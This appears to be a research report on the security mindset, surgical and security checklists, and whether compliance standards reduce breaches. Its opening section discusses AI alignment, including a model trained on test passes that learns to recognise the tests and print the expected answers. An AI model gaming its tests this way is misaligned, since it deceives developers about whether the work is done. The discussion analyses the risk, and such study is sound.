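Yudkowsky's larger concern in the dialogues is AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. He argues that attackers are dangerous because they search for the rare states in which a system breaks, and that other kinds of search can find such states too. If a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, training will favour whatever passes, which may include a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Training can therefore find a gap in the tests without any attacker being involved.

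Yudkowsky's advice for AI follows the password example. A developer might leave a system running overnight because it seems unlikely to become much more capable by morning. Yudkowsky would have the system measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves. He would also have operators approve each new capability before the system uses it, so that safety does not depend on someone reaching a stop button in time. This design does not assume that the system will improve slowly, but it still assumes that the measurement works, and Yudkowsky accepts that some other mistake could defeat it.

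Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which draws lessons about AI from space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison, arguing that machine learning is a different kind of field, where intuitions from computer security are unreliable. Security specialists can assume that intelligent adversaries are looking for flaws, but alignment researchers can't, because a model becomes an adversary only if its training makes it one, and the dispute is about how likely that is. Neural networks also tolerate damage unusually well. Researchers have deleted or reordered layers in some of them and found that they still worked fairly well, while few conventional programs would work if their parts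 were rearranged.

Pope's objection succeeds against anyone who argues that alignment must be hard because security is hard. Whether training produces models that work against their developers depends on facts about training, which an analogy can't establish. Yudkowsky has a reply on a narrower point, since a model can game its tests without being hostile, and tolerance of shuffled layers would not prevent this. It is still unclear how often such gaming is dangerous, and whether developers will find it early enough to fix it by ordinary trial and error. Adopting the security mindset takes a lot of effort, which is easier to justify if a single failure could be irreversible than if developers can fix problems as they find them.

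The dispute does not affect the protection of model weights, because the people trying to steal them are adversaries whichever side is right about training.

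## Do checklists work where they have been tested?

The case for a security mindset rests mostly on reasoning and interviews. Checklists have better evidence, although it comes from hospitals. Operations and complications are common enough for researchers to compare outcomes on a scale that is impractical for data theft. The hospital studies mainly test whether reminding competent people to do familiar things prevents harm.

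The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Some items concern the patient, such as identity, allergies and whether the patient received antibiotics in the past hour. Others get the team to talk to each other. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes any critical steps ahead.

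### Before and after in eight hospitals

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

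The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Any other improvement at the hospitals during those months, including extra care by staff who knew they were in a study, would make the checklist look more effective than it was. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit this problem, and found that having an observer in the room did not explain the fall in complications.

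The results from individual hospitals are more puzzling than the averages. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. At the hospital that improved most, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. That hospital had about a tenth of the patients but accounted for over a third of the overall fall in complications. The share of its patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of surgery fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. These changes seem consistent with the checklist working as intended.

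At another hospital, teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell there too, from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or the cause may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

Across the eight hospitals, teams completed all six steps for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after it. If the checklist caused the improvement, it did so even though compliance was far from complete.

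### A randomised order in Norway

Checklists are hard to test in an ordinary randomised trial, because a surgeon who used one for a randomly chosen half of her patients would still remember what was on it when she operated on the other half.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, instead used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually adopts the new practice, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started without the checklist. The first adopted it after three months, and the others followed at intervals of three to four weeks. For a while, some specialties used the checklist and others did not. If complications had fallen that winter for an unrelated reason, they should have fallen in both groups, so the researchers could have separated that change from the effect of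 the checklist.

Complications followed 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the checklist and 12.4% of the 3,083 operations after it. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference could be due to chance.

A lottery among only five specialties can't balance the groups well. Orthopaedics started using the checklist first, so it made up 55% of the operations analysed with the checklist and 33% of those without it, and orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients. After adjusting for specialty and other differences between patients, the researchers still found that the odds of a complication were nearly twice as high without the checklist.

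Teams completed all three parts of the checklist in 73% of the later operations, and 11.5% of those led to complications. In the remaining 820 operations, where teams skipped some or all of it, the rate works out at about 15%, also well below the original 19.9%. Completing part of the checklist may help, but some of the improvement probably came from the change in patients.

Haugen and colleagues also measured safety climate in the operating rooms and did not find the improvement they had expected. This counts against the view that a checklist can work only by changing the culture first. They did notice teams pausing, introducing themselves and holding briefings, and suggested that behaviour might change before culture does.

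Biccard, Rodseth and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of the efficacy of preoperative surgical safety checklists*, pooled the three randomised trials they could find and estimated that checklists cut deaths by 41% and complications by 36%. However, one trial, in Norway, supplied 5,295 of the 6,060 cases. In another, with 700 patients in India, the control group already had a checklist with nine of the WHO items, but only the nurses went through it. Fewer patients died when the whole team used a fuller version. Biccard and colleagues suspected bias in how the Indian researchers detected outcomes, and without that trial the estimated reduction in deaths was only borderline significant.

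### Three readings of the Ontario result

The most disappointing result came from Ontario, Canada, where the government required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists and nearly all of them adopted one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 operations in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after, at 101 hospitals. The adjusted risk of complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the risk of death from 0.71% to 0.65%. Neither change was statistically significant. Like Haynes and colleagues, Urbach and colleagues had no comparison group.

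A lack of statistical power probably does not explain the study's failure to detect a benefit for complications. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 10% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, so a fall of a third, like the one in the eight hospitals, would have been obvious. The interval for deaths was wider, from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The fall of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months. The study therefore makes a dramatic effect on deaths unlikely but does not rule out a smaller, worthwhile one.

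Another explanation is that the teams didn't really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, argued in an accompanying editorial that this was the most likely reason for the result, even though Ontario's hospitals had reported almost full compliance. He may well have been right, but if supporters credit the checklist with every success and blame every failure on poor use, no result could count against it. Herley and van Oorschot found the same problem with security advice. To avoid it, researchers need to watch how teams use the checklist before they know the outcome.

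Poor use would not excuse the policy either, because the policy's effect depends on how well hospitals use the checklist when a government orders them to. In Ontario, they apparently did not use it well enough to make a visible difference to complications.

The remaining possibility is that the checklist had little effect because hospitals already did most of what was on it. In the 2009 study, all four hospitals in richer countries, including one in Toronto, already gave antibiotics routinely in the operating room, compared with one of the four in poorer countries. A review of 25 studies, as summarised by the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, found fewer complications in resource-poor settings but no apparent benefit in developed nations. Norway is a clear exception, and complications also fell at the hospitals in richer countries in the 2009 study, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

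Scotland had a better result from national adoption. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014. The checklist was associated with a 37% relative reduction in deaths among surgical patients. Non-surgical patients showed no similar trend, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the reduction. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and the study cannot show how much of the reduction came from the rest of the programme.

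The Ontario result probably reflects both patchy use and limited room for improvement. It is good evidence that a mandate alone is unlikely to bring a large benefit, but much weaker evidence that a team gains nothing from using the checklist properly.

### What the reviews add

Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2017), in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, analysed records of 44,814 patients at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. Patients whose teams used a checklist had about half the odds of dying, but were just as likely to have complications. Teams that used checklists may have been better at saving patients who had complications, or they may have worked in better hospitals. When the researchers combined their data with ten other studies, checklist use was associated with 25% lower odds of death and 27% lower odds of complications. They warned that this too could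 reflect better care in hospitals where checklists are routine.

*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed this meta-analysis and two others with a standard quality tool. All three favoured the checklist, but each was rated "critically low" for confidence in its results.

One piece of evidence counts against a pure selection effect. If checklists were only a sign of a good hospital, patients there should do better in every respect. Sotto, Burian and Brindle (2021), in *Impact of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist Relative to Its Design*, combined earlier meta-analyses and found that the checklist improved what its designers had meant it to address. The only outcome after surgery that did not favour the checklist was deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, and the WHO list has no item on preventing clots. One exception is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if the items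 themselves matter.

The broadest recent review is *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), which covers 300 studies and more than seven million operations. Only 38% of the studies described how teams completed the checklist. Among those that did, the benefits were clearer for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths.

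### What observers saw

Records can be very misleading about how teams use a checklist. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, sent observers to 142 operations at a US children's hospital whose own data showed 100% compliance with the checks before the first cut. No operation included all 13 checks, and the average was about four.

Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations at five hospitals in the UK, where the checklist was national policy. Teams attempted the checks before the first cut in 87% of operations, but the checks at the end in only 9%. By then the surgeon may be keen to leave, and somebody has usually already done the remaining items, such as the sponge count.

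These small studies of particular hospitals can't show how common the gap is elsewhere. But Biccard and colleagues thought that even the two large randomised trials had probably overestimated compliance, because the clinicians who ran the checklist also reported on it. If so, the benefit of proper use could be larger than the trials measured.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care patients often have a central line, a tube into a large vein used to give drugs and take measurements. Bacteria can enter the bloodstream along it. In the Keystone project, intensive-care units in Michigan adopted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding insertion in the groin, and removing lines that patients no longer needed. Staff used a checklist when inserting a line and could stop a doctor who broke the rules, except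 in an emergency.

Pronovost and colleagues (2006) analysed data from 103 of the units. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months (a catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). The project had no comparison group, so the study could not measure how much rates would have fallen anyway.

England tried to repeat this success in a programme called Matching Michigan. Bion and colleagues (2013) reported that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, a drop of 60%. But the units joined in stages, and rates were also falling in units that had not yet joined. The decline did not speed up after staff received the programme's training. If every unit had joined at the same time, the drop would have looked like a repeat of Michigan's success.

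*Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study based on interviews and observation, helps explain this. In 11 of the 17 participating units it covered, the main or only response to the programme was setting up a system to collect infection data. Staff were mostly careful about hygiene when inserting lines, and they knew and widely used the recommended practices even in two units that had not joined. The English result therefore suggests that the programme added little because good practice had already spread, not that washing hands is useless.

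The infection counts also had problems. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections, and England set up a standard national surveillance system in response. Units that test more patients will find more infections, and companies with better monitoring likewise find more breaches.

In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2011) attributed the Michigan result to pressure on hospitals to join because others had, a network in which units compared progress, and regular feedback on infection rates. The project also persuaded staff that these infections were a problem they could solve by behaving differently, rather than an unavoidable result of treating very sick people. Dixon-Woods and colleagues rejected the popular story that a simple checklist was responsible. *The NASSS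 framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* reports that they saw the project as a "highly complex and context-specific social intervention".

This account is plausible, but it was constructed after the project had succeeded, and two of its authors had helped run the project. Without similar units that had the checklist but no network or feedback, nobody can work out how much each part contributed. Even if the account is right, the checklist still has a role, because a nurse who wants to stop a senior doctor is in a stronger position if she can point to a written step that everyone has agreed to follow.

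### A memory aid or proof of compliance

Pilots' checklists are memory aids. In 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight because its experienced crew had taken off with the controls locked. The US Army's pilots responded by writing short lists of steps for each stage of a flight. In a modern airliner, one pilot typically reads out an item and the other checks it and answers. They fix any problem they find before take-off, and they don't send their answers to a regulator afterwards.

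When a checklist serves as proof of compliance, people fill it in for a manager, auditor or customer who did not see the work. It tends to grow because it needs to cover everything that reader might ask about, and an honest "no" can cause trouble for the person who writes it. The quickest way to produce a complete record is to tick every box at the end of the day.

One form can serve both purposes, but the second can easily undermine the first. The US children's hospital's records showed every checklist as complete, although its teams mostly did not perform the checks. An auditor who sampled forty of those records would have found them all complete.

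A company that wants a checklist to work as a memory aid should keep it short, use it during the task, and let people answer "no" without penalty. If the company also needs evidence for outsiders, it could have someone observe a sample of the work, as Levy and colleagues did, instead of relying on the ticked boxes.

### What carries over to security

The medical results should apply best to steps that security staff already know are useful but sometimes forget. Closing an employee's accounts on their last day, deleting old copies of the weights and patching every server are like giving antibiotics before surgery. Hardly anyone disputes these steps and they take little skill, but people omit them because they are busy or assume somebody else has done them. A company that does these things 60% of the time has much to gain from a checklist, while one that already does them 98% of the time may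 get a result like Ontario's.

Permission to speak up should carry over too. A junior engineer who notices that a release lacks its second approval is in much the same position as the nurse in Michigan and needs managers who will back a decision to stop the release. Michigan's units also received regular figures on their infections. A security team could get similar feedback on unpatched servers or open accounts, though this would measure whether people followed the process, not whether anyone broke in.

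Feedback on actual harm is much harder to get in security. A surgeon usually learns within 30 days whether a patient has developed an infection, but data theft can go unnoticed. Hospitals can therefore test a checklist item and drop it if it doesn't help, while security teams rarely can.

The biggest difference between surgery and security is that a thief can respond to a checklist by switching to a route it leaves out. The WHO surgical checklist doesn't cover blood clots, but surgeons' attention to infections doesn't make clots more common. A security checklist may therefore reduce harm by less than it reduces forgotten steps.

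An attacker may also be one of the people filling in the checklist. Members of a surgical team nearly always want the patient to live, so when they tick a box falsely, they do it out of haste or boredom. An employee who plans to steal model weights, however, has a strong incentive to complete the checklist perfectly.

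## Do compliant organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Security has no equivalent of the surgical trials, so the closest evidence comes from studies that compare organisations' security controls with their insurance claims, infected computers or reported breaches. These studies suggest that organisations that expose little to the internet and install updates quickly have fewer incidents. It is much less clear that certificates reduce breaches, although the UK government says it has proof that one does.

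### Eighteen studies of security controls

Woods and Böhme concluded in 2021 that nobody could yet say which security measures reduce harm. Three years later, Woods and Seymour reviewed the evidence again in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, this time including reports from insurers, brokers and security companies, which know about incidents that never become public. They accepted only studies that used data from real systems facing real attackers and that related security controls to an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. Eighteen studies qualified, eleven from industry and seven from academia.

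The studies tested 128 variables in total. They measured different outcomes, such as insurance claims or infected computers, so Woods and Seymour could not average the results. Instead, they grouped similar controls and looked for those that consistently ranked near the top across studies.

The strongest predictor of incidents was attack surface, meaning the parts of an organisation's systems that an attacker can reach. An organisation can shrink it by "hardening" its computers, which includes switching off services that nobody needs. Marsh, an insurance broker, compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. For each of eleven controls, it divided the claim rate among organisations that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". Six of the results were:

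| Control | Claim rate without it, divided by claim rate with it |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

The figure of 5.58 means that if 1% of organisations that harden their systems make a claim, 5.58% of the others do. Marsh did not adjust for other differences between the two groups, so those differences probably explain some of the gap.

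Part of a company's attack surface also comes from its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of claims. A company can't do much about its size, so the top ranking of attack surface overstates what hardening alone can achieve.

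How quickly organisations install security updates came second. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to claim. Those running software that its maker no longer supports had 3.69 times the odds of claiming, the largest effect in Coalition's report. Unsupported software is dangerous because nobody issues fixes for it. But companies that still rely on it have probably neglected other parts of their security too, so a simple comparison probably overstates the effect of the software itself.

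Insurers also found large differences in claim rates between products that do the same job. At-Bay recorded a claim rate of 0.19% for firms running their own Microsoft email servers and 0.07% for firms using Google's email service. Coalition found that organisations with exposed devices from Fortinet, which sells remote-access equipment, were three times as likely to claim. An auditor who checks only that staff connect through a remote-access system would pass both the riskier and the safer products.

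Much of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Microsoft and Google studied their own login systems and might not have published bad results. Seymour worked for Coalition, whose report is one of the eighteen, although the article declares no conflict of interest. Woods and Seymour take some comfort from the top-ranked measures being tasks for an IT team rather than products. This is only partly reassuring, because BitSight and SecurityScorecard, which supplied data for several of the studies, sell ratings based on external scans of companies' systems, which are good at detecting exposed services and missing updates. Few of the studies examined controls inside the network, so a control may rank low, or not at all, because nobody has measured it well.

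### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from an app. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Yet it came last among Marsh's eleven controls. Its ratio of 1.44 means that organisations with multi-factor authentication had about 31% fewer claims than those without it.

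Woods and Seymour offer patchy use as one explanation. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of being broken into during a year. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one is about 63%. If multi-factor authentication stops 99% of attacks and protects every account, the chance falls to 1%. If it protects only half the accounts, the chance falls only to 40%, but the company may still answer "yes" on the questionnaire.

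They also suggest that Marsh's clients, which tend to be large, face more capable attackers. A study of Google accounts gives this some support. Login checks that relied on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks got past them four times as often. The figure for targeted attacks is more relevant to an AI developer.

But the Microsoft and Marsh results may be compatible, because multi-factor authentication protects logins and attackers can get in other ways, such as through an unpatched server. If 31% of claims began with a stolen password, a control that stopped nearly all such attacks would reduce claims by only about 31%, even if every organisation implemented it perfectly.

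### Having a control and using it well

Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. In their review's best example, ransomware victims that kept backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as those that did not. But 65% of victims that were able to recover paid, compared with 84% of those that were not. An auditor who checked only that backups existed would have missed this difference.

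However, the largest effect among the review's insurance-claim results comes from a yes-or-no question. Marsh asked organisations whether they used hardening techniques, without measuring how well they used them, and claim rates differed more than fivefold between those that answered yes and those that answered no. The conclusion about implementation is plausible, but a proper test would measure both the presence and the quality of the same control, and few of the studies did.

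Woods and Seymour also think that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. This is more of an argument than a finding, because none of the results they report compares organisations before and after such a rule. It is a good argument for patching, though. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known vulnerabilities, so a company that fixed those within two days and left the rest for months might well be safer than one that fixed every flaw within 30 days in no particular order. Only the second company would comply with a rule that set a 30-day deadline. Woods and Seymour would prefer governments to help companies choose what to fix first, as the US government does by publishing a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

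### Cyber Essentials on paper and in surveys

Studying compliance, as opposed to individual controls, requires a standard that many organisations have met and some record of what happened to them afterwards. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme comes closest to providing both. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which its board signs off and an outside body reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Certificates last a year.

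Cyber Essentials began in 2014 with a study of attacks on several large organisations. Officials judged that one or more of the scheme's five controls would have stopped those attacks, according to Anne W in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 post by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). That is a sensible way to choose controls, but it relies on hindsight. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) warns that the scheme does not address more advanced, targeted attacks.

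In work published in 2019, a team led by Jose Such tested the controls on paper. The team drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of about ten thousand real ones and checked them against the networks of small firms. (Woods and Seymour describe four hypothetical firms, while DSIT refers to a survey of 20.) Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these, partly dealt with 29%, and did nothing about the remaining two vulnerabilities. In an earlier version of the test, from 2015, the controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities, compared with none when they were absent.

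These figures greatly overstate how much the controls protect firms. Such's team assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many do not. A firm that did would, almost by definition, be safe from most flaws that have a fix. Attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random. If they exploit about 5% of them, that is about seven of the 137, and the test cannot show whether those seven are among the 95 or so that the controls fully block. Finally, hardly any business operates without a firewall, updates or passwords, so a firm with no controls is the wrong baseline for judging what certification adds.

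For the 2024 evaluation, the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It relied largely on opinions and did not try to measure the effect on successful attacks, because these may be infrequent and organisations may be reluctant to disclose them. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats.

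The organisations without certificates reported similarly high levels of understanding and confidence. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence among the uncertified organisations. They may be right, but the certified organisations could be overconfident too, and the survey results can't show whether either group was.

Certificate holders also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme. If so, certification changed little for them, and any difference in their breach rate would mostly reflect a selection effect. The survey is also weak evidence about typical British organisations, because certification bodies passed the questionnaire on to their own customers, only 6% of the uncertified organisations that the researchers telephoned took part, and the researchers did not match the two groups in detail.

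The evaluation also found that, of 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but little better evidence exists. Woods and Seymour report no result for ISO 27001, SOC 2 or the payment-card industry's standard.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

On the day DSIT published the evaluation, the cyber security minister Feryal Clark said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. She based this on a figure from outside the evaluation, that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim.

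IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the government, had published the figure seven weeks earlier in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). Anne W attributed the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In 2023 the NCSC had published a lower figure, 80%, based on 2022 claims. According to DSIT, that figure came from a comparison with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

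Officials have since repeated the 92% figure without adding detail. It appears in NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) and in DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), whose footnote cites counts of certificates and the NCSC's own web page. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *Businesses urged to "lock the door" on cyber criminals*, presents it as the previous year's figure, "proving it works". None of these documents gives the number of policies or claims behind the figure, or describes the uncertified policyholders.

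Those details matter because the two groups may differ in how readily they claim. A certified organisation gets £25,000 of cover at no extra cost if it is based in the UK, has a turnover under £20 million and opts in. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a firm with its own insurance can opt out. Some presumably keep both policies and would claim on the larger one after a serious breach, while others may forget they have the free one. If the uncertified organisations paid for their cover, they would be more likely to remember it, and some may have bought it because they expected to need it.

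Suppose certification halves the yearly breach rate, from 2% to 1%. If uncertified organisations claim on this policy for 80% of their breaches and certified ones for 20%, the yearly claim rates will be 1.6% and 0.2%. The claim rate will then be 88% lower for certified organisations, although certification has cut breaches by only 50%.

Careful firms may also be heavily overrepresented among certified organisations. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, a 2024 news report, calculated that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate.

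The rise from 80% to 92% fewer claims is itself a reason for caution. Certified organisations' claim rate fell from 20% of other organisations' rate to 8%, although the basic set of controls had not changed. If there were few claims, chance could explain this drop, and so could a change in the comparison group.

On Marsh's scale, 92% fewer claims equals a ratio of 12.5, more than twice the figure for hardening. Five controls together might outperform any one of them, but Gandal and colleagues estimated that six similar precautions roughly halved incidents in the riskiest large firms. A reduction of about half seems a more reasonable guess for small firms facing opportunistic criminals, and it would still make a cheap certificate worth having.

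IASME also reports that security incidents fell by about 80% after St James's Place, a wealth management company, required its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. The company itself supplied this before-and-after figure, which has no comparison group.

The government could learn more by allocating certification support at random. IASME's summary describes a programme that helped 311 small organisations obtain Cyber Essentials Plus at no cost. If officials had picked them by lottery from a longer list of applicants, they could have compared incidents between applicants who were chosen and those who were not. A sample of 311 would reveal only a large effect, which is the size of effect ministers claim.

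Surveys can also be biased in the opposite direction, because firms improve their security after an attack. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years. Organisations that suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by a later interview, while minor incidents led to no clear change.

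### Hospitals that may have bought security for show

If implementation matters as much as Woods and Seymour think, organisations that adopt controls symbolically should benefit little from them. Angst, Block and colleagues tried to test this in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (2017), using records of more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They measured each hospital's security investment by counting how many technologies it used from a short list that included firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

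They had no direct information on whether hospitals used these technologies properly, so they inferred it with a statistical model. The model assumes that the hospitals belong to two hidden groups, and that within each group the chance of a breach, *p*, follows its own path over time:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is the number of years since 2005, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how fast the risk rises or falls. Both *a* and *b* can depend on how many security technologies a hospital has. The software fits two paths to the breach records and estimates the probability that each hospital belongs to each group.

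Breaches rose steeply in one group and levelled off after 2006 in the other. Angst and colleagues then compared the hospitals in each group. They had predicted, from theories of how organisations respond to outside pressure, that symbolic adopters would more often be small, old, for-profit, faith-based, part of a small hospital system and slow to try new technology. The group with rising breaches matched all these predictions, so they labelled it symbolic. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but these were mostly in the other group.

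Having more security technology was not associated with fewer breaches in either group. In the substantive group, each additional technology was associated with about 46% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and this relationship did not change significantly afterwards. The symbolic group showed no clear relationship in 2005, but the relationship worsened by about 6% a year.

Angst and colleagues' estimates don't really support their conclusion that symbolic adoption makes security investment less effective. Carried forward to 2013, the estimates imply that each extra technology was associated with 72% higher odds of a breach in the substantive group and 43% higher odds in the symbolic group. These numbers are imprecise, but the conclusion would require the increase to be larger in the symbolic group. That group did end up with far more breaches, but this doesn't show that it got less out of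 each technology.

The labels are also partly circular, because the model sorted hospitals by their breach records and the researchers then called the group with the worse record symbolic. The correct predictions about size, age and ownership give the label some support, but those traits could lead to breaches for other reasons. For example, a small hospital may use all the security technology it has bought and still have nobody on duty at night to respond to an alarm.

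The researchers' breach count is also a problem. When a hospital system reported a breach, they recorded one at every hospital in the system, because most of the hospitals shared a patient index with the rest of their system. This gave them 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. The yearly count rose from 9 to 202 and then fell to 37, which looks more like breaches at a few large chains than 202 separate failures. The two hidden groups may therefore partly reflect which chains suffered a breach.

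Symbolic adoption does happen, as it did with the surgical checklist at the US children's hospital. But to measure its effect on security, researchers would have to observe how staff use the controls, as Levy and colleagues did in the operating room, rather than infer how staff use them from the breaches.

### Voluntary and required investment

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson compared security that healthcare organisations bought before a breach with security they bought in response to one. Proactive investment was associated with fewer later failures than reactive investment, but its benefit was smaller where the organisation was under external pressure to invest. They concluded that voluntary investment does more good than required investment.

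This fits the idea that people make better use of tools they chose themselves. It may also be a selection effect, since organisations that invest voluntarily probably already have capable security staff, who would get more out of any product.

Requirements can still be useful under either explanation. Suppose that a control cuts an organisation's breaches by 30% if the organisation adopts it voluntarily and by 10% if a regulator forces it to, and that all organisations start with the same risk. If 20% of organisations volunteer, they will prevent 6% of all breaches. Forcing the other 80% to adopt the control will prevent another 8%, which is more than the volunteers prevent, even though the control is only a third as effective in each of those organisations.

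## How can an organisation pass its audits and stay insecure?

A security rule helps only if it requires the right thing and somebody notices when the organisation breaks it. Auditors certified the US retailer Target as compliant with the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and that November it suffered a massive data breach (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020, *Compliance Cautions*). The case alone doesn't show why. The standard may not have covered the route the thieves used, the auditors may have missed something it did cover, or they may have relied on false evidence. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because even an honest auditor can't find violations of a rule that isn't in the standard.

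### Perfect compliance with a flawed standard

Stevens and colleagues asked how insecure an organisation could be if it followed a standard exactly and did nothing more. They audited the text of three standards rather than any organisation. Publication 1075, from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), applies to government agencies that receive federal tax data. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to everyone who handles card payments. CIP 007-6 applies to large electricity systems in North America.

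Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, reviewed the standards. At least three of them separately read each standard line by line and noted any phrase that could lead to poor security if someone followed it literally. They discarded issues on which they could not all agree, which left 148: 81 in the tax publication, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid standard. They then rated how likely each issue was to cause trouble and how bad the trouble would be. They rated 28 issues as high or extremely high risk, and 60 as low.

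One high-risk issue is that the tax publication describes how to restore a system after a compromise but doesn't require technicians to check that the backup is clean. An agency could follow the procedure exactly and reinstall the attacker's software along with its own files. The card standard's safeguards applied only to the part of the network that held card data. A company could pass with no protection on neighbouring machines, and an intruder might reach the card data through them.

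Some rules encouraged bad security. The tax publication required regular password changes, which tempt people to write their new passwords down near their desks. The card standard required assessors to do extra checks on companies that had automated monitoring, so a company worried about failing those checks could avoid them by not having automated monitoring.

Other rules were vague. The tax publication calls for a review of access policy every three years or after a "significant change", but it doesn't define "significant" or specify who should do the review, so a recruiter with no security training could do it. Confusion about who was responsible for which task was a key problem at Duke Energy, according to the grid regulator, which fined the company $10 million for 127 security violations.

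The grid standard had the fewest issues, and Stevens and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three. But it is also by far the shortest, and it has about one issue for every four controls, the same as the tax publication. The card standard has one for every 18.

Four experts who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of the issues, with the riskiest ones overrepresented. They confirmed 36, judged ten plausible in other organisations, and rejected three. They confirmed 35 of the 40 issues assessed from the tax and card standards, but only one of the nine from the grid standard. The one expert on the grid standard had helped write the family of standards it belongs to, and explained that other documents in the family deal with many of the gaps. That expert may have been defending their own work, but also knew the other documents better than the researchers did.

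An organisation could already be protected against a confirmed issue. Two New York City officials confirmed 17 of the 20 issues they assessed from the tax publication, but the city had already dealt with several of them through measures the publication doesn't require, such as an automatic alert when a new device joins the network. The 148 issues are therefore ways a compliant organisation could be insecure. Nobody counted how many organisations were insecure for these reasons, or how many suffered a breach.

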